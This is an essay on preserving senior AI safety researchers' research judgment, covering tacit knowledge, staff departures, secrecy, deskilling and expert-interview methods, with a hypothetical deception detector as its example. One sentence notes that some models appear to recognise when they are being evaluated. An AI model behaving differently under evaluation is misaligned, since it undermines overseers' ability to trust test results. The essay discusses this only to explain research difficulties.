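# Capturing the Tacit Judgment of Senior AI Safety Researchers

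## What research judgment is and why much of it goes unsaid

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the technical side of the field into four areas: assessing risks, developing systems that people can trust, controlling those systems after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make systems pursue what people intend.

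Researchers constantly have to choose which question to take up, which experiment to run first, whether to believe a surprising result and when to stop. Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to make these choices well without knowing how they will turn out. Senior researchers seem to have more of it than newcomers, but they can explain only part of how they choose, so their judgment is hard to teach and easy to lose when they leave.

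The problem has become more urgent as AI systems take over the execution of research. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs mentored fellowships for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees expected demand for junior execution work to fall within two to five years and demand for taste and strategic judgment to rise. MATS Research describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill for technical safety work, and the most elusive.

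### What the term covers

Definitions of research taste vary in breadth. In his rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, equates taste with choosing good problems. The tag page *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". MATS Research also includes scoping a project and setting priorities without constant guidance. The broader sense is more useful here because a researcher picks a new project perhaps once or twice a year but decides every week whether an odd result deserves attention.

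In a hypothetical example, a junior researcher builds a detector that flags deceptive answers, meaning those a language model gives in order to mislead. The detector scores 96% on cases kept out of its training. The junior researcher wants to write up the result, but a senior colleague first asks for a test on honest mistakes, where the model gives a false answer only because it got something wrong. The new test set is half deceptive answers and half honest mistakes, so random guessing would score 50%. The detector scores 58%. It had mostly learned to spot false answers, because in the original data every deceptive answer was false and every honest answer was true.

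The general lesson is to check for confounds, which are features that accompany the thing under study and could produce the result instead. Anyone can repeat this, including an AI model or a newcomer who has learned only the vocabulary, and the junior researcher had presumably read it many times. But the data could also have been confounded by the length of the answers, their topic, the wording of the prompts, or the habits of whoever wrote the deceptive scenarios. Each would take days to rule out, and nobody can rule out all of them. The hard part was knowing which confound to suspect and that it was worth spending a week on.

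Factual knowledge doesn't supply this judgment. The junior researcher already knew that models make honest mistakes. Some larger-scale evidence, from AI systems rather than people, suggests that reading widely and choosing what to research are separate skills. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Given a topic, four of the six models cited up to three times as diversely as the human papers did. But the proposals matched the human papers' ideas only about 18% as often as those papers matched one another's.

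Research judgment also differs from technical skill. The detector's code may have been flawless. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an AI critic assesses plans for the best *first* alignment experiment on a proposal. Its prompt lists "overall taste in experiment selection" separately from "the soundness of experiment plans", since a plan can be sound and still be the wrong thing to do first. Employers have trouble telling judgment from skill. Some of those MATS Research interviewed found three-month fellowships too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision.

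Judgment also differs from opinions about AI risk, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how soon very capable systems will arrive. Two people who disagree on both could still ask for the same test of the same detector. These opinions do affect judgment somewhat, since the dangers a person expects will influence which problems look worth solving. It seems best to take a person's opinions as given and ask how well they choose in light of them.

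### Polanyi on knowing and telling

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, whose best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that a cyclist may have no idea how cyclists keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride happily.

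Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on hundreds of small features without noticing them. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses assembled a likeness, but the composite was still only one clue among others. The two kinds of awareness also interfere with each other. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a person who concentrates fully on the elements of a skill can no longer perform it. Experts may therefore be unable to say how they do something because they know the details only by using them, not because they are lazy or secretive.

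These details may still be put into words eventually. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that taking a performance apart deepens understanding if the learner then puts it back together. But the pupil still has to work out alone what the explanation leaves out. For example, medical students who have learned every symptom from a textbook still need to see patients to learn diagnosis.

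Polanyi also cites experiments that bear on whether we should believe experts' explanations. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Judging a research project is very different from recognizing a syllable, but the senior colleague in the example could make the same mistake, saying that 96% "looked too high for so little data" when the real trigger was something else.

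Polanyi also applied the idea of tacit knowledge to choosing research problems. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* reproduced in the blog post *more Meno*, he says that to see a problem is to see something hidden, a coherence among facts that nobody has yet understood, and that the problem is good if this intimation turns out to be true. A Mars Hill Audio commentary describes his related notion of "strategic intuition", which a scientist uses to judge whether a possible discovery would justify the resources it would take. This is similar to judging whether a test is worth a week of work. These passages are philosophy and do not show how much of any given research decision is tacit.

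### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists try to pass on what they know. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The journals contained good instructions, but as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), nobody could make the laser work without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. One reason was that the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and their wire was too long.

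Collins later concluded that "tacit knowledge" had been covering three different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them by what stands in the way of saying them:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is what people could say but have not said. Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may simply not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** lives in the body, including the brain. Humans cannot ride a bicycle by calculating, but a formula for balancing one exists and a fast enough robot might use it.
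- **Collective tacit knowledge** exists only in a community, and people acquire it by taking part. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how imperfect a loaf may be and still count as acceptable is a matter of shared social judgment.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge but, as far as anyone can foresee, not collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner.

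Collins did not study AI safety researchers, so sorting their judgment into these kinds relies on analogy. A good deal of it is probably relational. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls one common case "mismatched salience." A new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, the expert and the learner focus on different ones, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. A senior safety researcher, for example, may have seen two earlier detectors fail on honest mistakes and never thought to mention it, but would if asked a good question.

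Some of this judgment looks somatic, if that category can include a trained brain's quick sense that a graph is wrong or a score of 96% is suspect. This takes no physical skill, but the recognition may happen faster than the researcher can follow. Some is surely collective, such as the shared standards for how much evidence the field demands before it will say that a model "deceived" someone, or for which objections a reviewer will take seriously. No single researcher holds these standards alone. If Collins is right, written records will capture this collective part worst.

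Tim Thornton reasonably objects, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that Collins's account shifts from describing what people know to describing how a task works. Some laser builders had short wires only because they had copied a design with short wires. Nobody knew that the length mattered, so it is odd to say that anyone had tacit *knowledge* of it. Similarly, senior researchers may have copied some of their good habits from an old laboratory without ever knowing the reason for them, and such habits can fail without warning when conditions change.

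### Why safety research leans on judgment

Judgment would matter much less if researchers could quickly test every idea and keep what worked. Olah points out that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. Most sciences have this problem, but safety research has further difficulties.

Success can be hard to recognise. Collins first studied gas lasers, and a working one made the laboratory wall smoke. The early gravitational-wave detectors he studied later gave no such sign. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything, so repeating the experiment could not settle who was right. Claims about whether an AI system is deceptive or safe are often closer to the gravitational-wave case.

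Another is which way errors tend to push a result. In the sapphire study, Collins followed attempts to measure how long a crystal rings. A careless experimenter lets the crystal lose energy and gets a reading that is too low, so a high reading is fairly good evidence. Collins contrasts this with experiments on telepathy, where many kinds of leakage can produce a positive result. The deception detector is like the telepathy experiments because it could score 96% for many reasons other than detecting deception, and someone has to suspect the right one.

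Much safety work concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can now test. Even for existing systems, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports persistent difficulty in inferring real-world risk from laboratory evaluations. Some models now show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, which weakens trust in the results. A deception detector that passes every test today may still face a later model that deceives in some other way. Researchers currently have to judge whether today's result is evidence about that model.

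### Is taste just seniority or fashion?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that senior researchers have this ability. What people call "taste" may just be seniority, or agreement with whatever the field currently likes.

There is evidence for the suspicion. MATS Research found that the dominant hiring signal in AI safety is having worked with, or been endorsed by, someone the field already trusts. This may be sensible, since such people have seen the candidate work, but it also means that people with a reputation for taste decide who else has it. Olah advises researchers to ask where their community's taste has been wrong over the past few years. Christian Szegedy, one of the researchers whose suggestions Olah collected, attributed most of his research errors to heeding criticism from respected mentors. Olah saw much truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because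 people who ignored their mentors and failed are not around to give advice.

Fashion can distort measurements of taste. Zhong and colleagues score taste by resemblance to what a community went on to publish, and a community can publish a great deal of work that turns out not to matter. To check for this, they asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 out of 100 on expected success, against 54 for those that did, and they concluded that the unmatched ideas were weaker and not merely overlooked. But the model whose proposals matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, also got the lowest ratings for quality. The reviewers were also judging expected success, so they may have shared the community's fashions.

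Experts do not always agree either. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), expert annotators compared proposals from a trained model with proposals derived from published papers, and they were unanimous on only 5–12% of comparisons. The proposals were of similar quality overall, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Even high agreement among safety researchers would not answer the sceptic, since people trained in the same school may agree because of that training.

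In the sapphire story, the Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian measurements after a few days in the Moscow laboratory, because of the care they saw there. They kept believing through months of failed attempts to reproduce the measurements, and in 1999 they finally got the high reading. Their trust was justified, but a charming and careless colleague might have won it too, and one success is not enough to tell how often such impressions are right.

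Predictions would provide better evidence. Senior and junior researchers could receive the same unpublished results and background facts, with names removed. Each would predict which results will survive further testing, and say which confound they would check first and how much time they would spend on it. Someone would then run the checks, including those nobody recommended, and count both the problems found and the weeks wasted on false suspicions. If the seniors do clearly better, including on unfashionable topics, they have a skill worth recording. An advantage that appears only when names are visible reflects deference, and one that appears only when success means publication or citation is more likely to reflect fashion.

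This would work for the detector, where a week's work gives an answer, but much less well for claims about systems that do not exist yet. For those claims, the best available evidence may be a researcher's record on checkable questions, and relying on it means assuming that the skill carries over.

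## How judgment is lost, and what the loss costs

If senior safety researchers do make better choices than newcomers, their field can still lose the benefit in five ways. People resign or die. A group closes, and the standards its members kept up together are lost. An organisation keeps its work secret, so the judgment survives but nobody outside learns from it. Researchers hand tasks to AI systems and get out of practice. And judgment can go out of date when the AI systems on which someone learned it are replaced.

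Good records could limit the damage from departures, closures, secrecy and lack of practice. They cannot help when the judgment is out of date, and they might lead people to repeat an old mistake for longer.

Many departures from AI safety groups, and closures of those groups, have known dates, but nobody seems to have measured how well a group chose its projects before and after one. We know from documents who left, when and sometimes why, but claims about the effect on judgment are mostly supposition.

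### People who leave

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team and, according to Quartz, planned to absorb its work into other research efforts.

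Many of their colleagues left too. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company that April. Kokotajlo estimated, from outside the company, that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that only about 16 remained by August. He added that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Goldman names eight researchers who left, besides the two leaders. The remaining staff plausibly also lost the people who remembered which approaches had failed, but neither Goldman nor Kokotajlo gives an example.

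More departures followed in February 2026, when safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A protest like this is evidence of a dispute about what AI companies should do, but only weak evidence that research skill has been lost.

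People who leave a company also tend to keep working. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic by July 2026. They took their judgment with them, so the field as a whole may have lost little. But knowledge specific to one company is less useful elsewhere. For example, a researcher might know that their old company's test data contains a misleading pattern. That is no use in the new job, and the old team may not know to ask about it.

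### Groups that close

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, and it became an early centre of research on AI risk. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

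Because of the freeze, the Future of Humanity Institute eventually lost its lead researchers and a promising group of junior ones, and a large part of a £13.3 million grant went unspent, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote it as the institute's final report and acknowledges that it is one person's perspective and not unbiased.

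Sandberg also recorded that the institute gave researchers contracts of two or three years, offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, held very few planning meetings, and tolerated eccentrics. A member whom Sandberg quotes thought that an administrator who copied this structure would be running a cargo cult, because everything depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. This is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

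The same member thought the culture had already spread to other networks. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its closing statement that alumni would continue its research at Oxford and elsewhere, and its largest team had left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Whether the institute's way of choosing problems survived the closure is a matter of opinion, and the available opinions come from people who were fond of the institute.

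A more tangible loss occurred at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its Agent Foundations team, which did mathematical work on how reasoning systems behave, would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group that MIRI would sponsor financially. One member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that dealing with this decision and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year. Demski planned to continue the same research. The documented loss is therefore months of a specialist's time and a shared workplace, while the judgment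 probably survived.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi considered a much more drastic loss in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers and the history of national programmes, they argued that the technology depends partly on judgment that designers learn from experienced colleagues and from practice. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the documents would survive, but eventually nobody could use them with confidence. A society could "uninvent" a technology in the limited sense that a later government could still acquire it, but would have to partly reinvent it rather than simply copy it.

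This forecast is based on interviews and history, not measurement. A smaller case lends it some support. An essay on the research blog Nintil describes attempts to make a material that a weapons programme had last produced decades earlier. The work took years and millions of dollars, even though the new team had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project. Success had depended on a feature of the old process that nobody on the original team knew about, so interviews could not have revealed it.

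AI safety could lose the judgment behind a single approach that only a handful of people pursue, such as Agent Foundations, though it is nowhere near losing a whole generation of practitioners. If those few specialists took other jobs for ten years, their papers would remain, but a newcomer might have to rediscover which directions had failed.

### Work that stays secret

A closure at least puts people back into circulation. Secrecy can stop judgment from spreading while everyone stays in their jobs.

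Published papers leave out a great deal even when nobody has a policy of secrecy. Collins found that nobody managed to build the gas laser from journal articles alone, or by relying on an intermediary who had never built one. Some people who had contact with a successful builder also failed. Part of the trouble was rivalry, since scientists could answer a competitor's questions truthfully without volunteering everything they knew. The rest involved details, such as the need for a short wire, that builders did not realise they should mention.

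Collins interviewed people at a modest number of laboratories and could not assign some of them to work only from papers, so the study does not establish how often written instructions fail. It also concerned a physical device, whereas many safety experiments run in software, and a team that releases its code and data lets others repeat the experiment almost exactly. But they still won't learn which experiments the team abandoned first, or why. Collins later suggested an improvement that takes little effort, quoted in the essay on Nintil, which is that authors should report how difficult a result was to obtain. His sample entry describes 17 months and about 165 runs before the first success, and around 7 runs for each new sample afterwards.

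In 2018, MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stayed inside unless someone decided to release them. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. He also doubted that half-formed ideas were much use to outsiders. He argued that most scientists could ignore Michael Faraday's long notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more difficulty attracting and evaluating recruits.

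The Faraday comparison counts against the policy, because Maxwell produced the equations by reading Faraday. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff were leaving. Outsiders could not help determine which explanation was right because MIRI had kept the technical details private. How much they would have learned from those details is unknown, but a careful internal record would at least have let MIRI release them later. Demski came to think that secretive work goes significantly more slowly because it lacks the feedback loops of public work, though others at MIRI disagreed.

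Companies also restrict what their researchers publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing drafts, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal were reluctant to start a project. A former researcher there told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If so, anyone trying to learn judgment from the company's papers is learning from a skewed sample.

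People who left were not always free to talk. According to MIRI's summary of reporting by Vox, OpenAI had bound former staff to agreements that barred them from criticising the company, under threat of losing their shares. In 2024 it told them it would not enforce the agreements.

### Work handed to AI

Judgment presumably needs practice. If an AI system plans, runs and interprets the experiments, a researcher gets fewer chances to notice that a detector's 96% score looks suspicious. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had changed completely in three years, with AI agents now building entire software features. Experienced engineers spotted poor designs in the generated code. Junior engineers often accepted it and produced tangled code that someone else had to rewrite.

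This is a reason to worry that newcomers will never form the judgment, but not evidence that senior people are losing theirs, because MATS Research collected interview impressions and did not test anyone's skill over time.

The safety field has no such test, but medicine has something close to one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the researchers could not fully correct for. Spotting a growth is also a quick visual task, unlike choosing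 an experiment, so the fading of research judgment remains a supposition. A laboratory could check for it by keeping a set of old results with known flaws and asking its staff each year to find the flaws unaided.

### Judgment that goes out of date

Recording researchers' judgment also preserves their mistakes, as MIRI's history shows. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024), its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had decided that this was completely wrong. An interview with the founders in 2001, however good, would have recorded the mistake. The institute later moved from building communities concerned with existential risk to mathematical research in 2013, more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and policy and public communication in 2023.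 In 2018, Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected the new research programme to die soon, but it stopped being MIRI's main effort about two years later.

Only some of this is judgment going out of date. The founders' view of intelligence and morality was, by Yudkowsky's own later account, wrong from the start. The change in 2023 was partly a response to new facts, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected and the public was more receptive to warnings. MIRI (2024), in its end-of-year update, also concluded that alignment research across the field had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. That assessment is still disputed, and it was disputed inside MIRI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued in a note to the January strategy update that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the long run.

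Narrower technical judgment can also become outdated. Someone who learned to evaluate models that never recognised a test may trust the same test too much when a newer model does recognise it. Judgment could become outdated more often if AI systems outperform experienced researchers. A record of such judgment should therefore include its date, the models it concerned and what would make the researcher abandon it, so that a later reader can at least tell that it may no longer apply.

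### When a leading scientist dies

None of the safety cases measures how losing a senior person affects a field. The best measurements come from the life sciences, where economists have used early deaths as a natural experiment. People resign or close groups for reasons that may themselves affect the research, while a sudden death is much less likely to be related to how the work was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent academic scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a death, the coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close the coauthors' research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.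 This suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas and not just a helpful colleague nearby.

The later study points the other way. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the small research areas around 452 stars who had died. After a star's death, collaborators published less in these areas, but papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6% on average and made up for the decline within about five years. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had held posts from which they could block rivals, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own area.

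The two results are compatible. A death hurts the people who relied on the star and opens the area to people who had stayed away. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the area's work comes from the star's circle. Suppose, for example, that collaborators cut their papers in the area by a fifth while everyone else publishes 8.6% more. If collaborators wrote a share *c* of the papers, total output changes by 0.086(1 − *c*) − 0.2*c*. Output rises by about 6% if *c* is 10%, breaks even at roughly 30%, and falls by about 6% at 50%.

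The fifth is an assumption, and the 8.6% comes from well-funded, mature sciences. Still, a young field is more likely to lose out when a leader leaves, because it has few leaders, many of its active researchers will have worked with one of them, and it has fewer people to train replacements. MATS Research found that safety organisations already lack senior mentors, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. So when a senior person leaves, the loss probably includes researchers who never get trained, which neither study of star scientists was designed to measure.

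A young field cannot count on newcomers either. In the 2019 study, outsiders entered less readily where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled funding and journals. Transformer describes a similar situation in AI safety, where a tight circle of donors and researchers are often friends, housemates or partners of people at the organisations they work with. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, so many outsiders are willing to join, but they need someone inside to let them in. Most departures in AI safety are not deaths, and a leader who moves to a rival company can still advise funders and discourage challengers. Outsiders may therefore not get the opening that a death would give them. However, former colleagues can still call the leader for advice.

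Both studies count papers and citations, so they cannot show whether anyone's choice of problems got better or worse. But the coauthors' lasting decline is a reason to record what a senior researcher's colleagues would miss, such as reasons, failed attempts and warnings. The newcomers' success is a reason not to turn these into rules about which topics to fund, because a funder who followed a faithful record of a departed leader's preferences could go on keeping outsiders away.

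## Interviewing experts about decisions they have made

The simplest way to keep a senior researcher's reasons and warnings is to ask for them before the researcher leaves. Most people would start with a general question, such as how the researcher decides what to work on or which results to believe. The researcher will probably answer with good advice that a newcomer has already heard, such as to pick important problems, distrust surprising results and stop when progress stalls.

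Elicitation is any structured procedure for getting experts to reveal what they know. Psychologists have practiced it for decades, mostly with people such as firefighters, nurses and surgeons, using methods that avoid general questions.

### Why "how do you decide?" fails

Because the question isn't about a specific decision, the expert answers with a rule broad enough to cover any decision, such as "check for confounds", the general lesson from the deception detector.

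People also invent reasons afterwards, without meaning to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

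Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice report whatever fits their general theory of what usually causes such choices, rather than recalling what happened in their minds. The strongest evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. A senior researcher who says that a score of 96% "looked too high for so little data" may be doing the same. That is a respectable reason to doubt a result, but a colleague who had never seen the data could have given it.

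These experiments don't show that experts' explanations are worthless. Nisbett and Wilson admitted to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also accepted that people might explain a choice more accurately if interrupted while making it. Critics later argued that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable, and that researchers should ask when people have access to their reasons rather than whether they ever do. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real influence was both noticeable and a plausible cause. So a researcher who spent an afternoon weighing two experiments can probably give a fair account of that decision. A sudden suspicion about a graph is much harder to explain accurately, and such suspicions are a large part of why senior researchers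 are worth interviewing.

Experts also skip steps that have become automatic. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions in a list of 46 steps. In interviews about the same operation, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it, so prompting helped a lot but still missed about a third of the steps.

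Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar result for a different emergency operation, on the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview drew out far more of them, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so part of the difference may come from the surgeon rather than the method.

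The 70% figure has become a rule of thumb. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* applies it to medical experts in general, but the two surgical studies support it only for about a dozen surgeons and two operations, and the list for the cricothyrotomy contained only five decisions. The true rate may be higher, because Sullivan and colleagues built their list from interviews with surgeons, so any step that all of the surgeons forgot is missing from the list too. Nobody could draw up such a list for choosing a research problem, so nobody knows how much safety researchers leave out. They probably leave out at least as much as surgeons do, because surgeons perform the same operation many times and teach it.

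### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview technique that takes an expert back through one real, difficult decision in several passes. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while studying fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of an older technique for collecting accounts of critical incidents, with added questions about what the expert noticed and what made a case look typical. Interviewers have since used it in hospitals and the armed forces. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* reports its use with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, whose work is probably the closest of these to research.

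*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the interview as four "sweeps" through the same event. In the first, the interviewer and the expert choose an incident, which should be hard and must involve a decision that the expert made personally and that affected what happened. The expert then tells the story from start to finish while the interviewer mostly keeps quiet. At the end, the interviewer checks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it seemed to be over.

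In the second sweep, the interviewer tells the story back from notes and asks the expert to correct it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the turning points. In one study, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out the scenes it would need.

In the third sweep, the interviewer goes back to each turning point with prepared questions. What were you looking at? Which piece of information mattered most, and how did you know to trust it? Did the situation remind you of anything? What else did you consider doing, and why didn't you? How sure were you?

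In the last sweep, the interviewer asks "what if?" questions. In a study of referrals to intensive care, the interviewer asked consultants how a novice might have behaved differently, what they would change with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. The interviewer can also change one fact at a time and ask whether the expert would still have made the same choice. This is particularly useful for research judgment because it shows where a rule stops applying.

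These sweeps help with some of the problems above. An expert describing a particular afternoon can't fall back on general rules as easily. Each retelling gives the expert another chance to remember forgotten steps. Many of the questions are about what the expert saw, which people can often report better than the causes of their choices.

The method takes a lot of time, though. The study of emergency commanders required more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 people, not counting analysis. The interviewer also has to understand the expert's field well enough to follow the story and notice gaps in it, and people who know enough about AI safety to do that are usually busy with research. This is one reason people are interested in interviews run by AI.

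Experts may also misremember an incident or make up a stronger rationale for it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the method is not meant to recover exactly what happened or determine what the correct decision would have been. That defence may be fair in management research, but it is weak here, because a newcomer who copies a reason needs it to be the one that worked, and needs the decision to have been a good one. Research leaves better records than a fire does, so an interviewer can check a safety researcher's timeline against dated messages, saved code and meeting notes.

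### Thinking aloud, and the wider family of methods

In a think-aloud protocol, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task, and someone records it. This relies much less on memory than an account given afterward. Psychologists have found substantial forgetting and invention in such later accounts, so a running commentary is usually the better record of a short piece of work. A laboratory could give a senior researcher an unfamiliar result and record them thinking aloud about it for an hour.

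A person thinking aloud can report only what reaches their attention. If a researcher glances at a graph and feels that it is wrong, the recording may contain only "that's wrong." When a researcher gradually decides over six months that a project isn't worthwhile, interviewing them afterwards is more practical than having them think aloud throughout. Research groups already do some of their thinking aloud in meetings. Dunbar's *How scientists think* investigated scientific creativity by following scientists as they worked on current problems. Recording safety researchers' meetings would similarly capture their disagreements before they know who is right.

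The critical decision method is one of a family of methods called cognitive task analysis, used to find out what knowledge and thinking a difficult job requires. Most of these methods are interviews, sometimes combined with observation or documents. Militello (2026), who has worked on them for more than 30 years, places them within the study of naturalistic decision making, or how people make decisions in real working conditions.

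A quicker version, applied cognitive task analysis, starts with the job rather than an incident. The expert divides the task into three to seven steps and says which are hardest. The interviewer then asks about particular aspects of expertise, such as whether the expert has ever noticed something that others missed or has had to overrule what the equipment indicated. The results go into a table of difficult elements, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. Brown and colleagues recommend this version for finding out what skills a job needs, and the critical decision method for studying the decisions themselves. The critical decision method is probably better for research judgment, since people roughly agree on what skills a researcher needs but have trouble saying how anyone uses them.

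### Does training built from these interviews work?

Controlled trials have tested training based on cognitive task analysis in surgery. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants and pooled the randomised trials that reported comparable results. Trainees who learned from material based on cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on procedural knowledge and 2.06 higher on performance than trainees who learned conventionally. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average trainee in the first group scored higher on knowledge than about 91% of the second. These are very large effects for an educational method. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 20 studies, not limited to surgery, that found a smaller but still large effect of 0.87.

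Some of the advantage may come from how trainers delivered the material. In one trial, the group that learned from expert interviews used an interactive multimedia tool, while the comparison group read a technical manual. Each pooled result also combines only four trials, and only one of the 12 studies measured patient outcomes.

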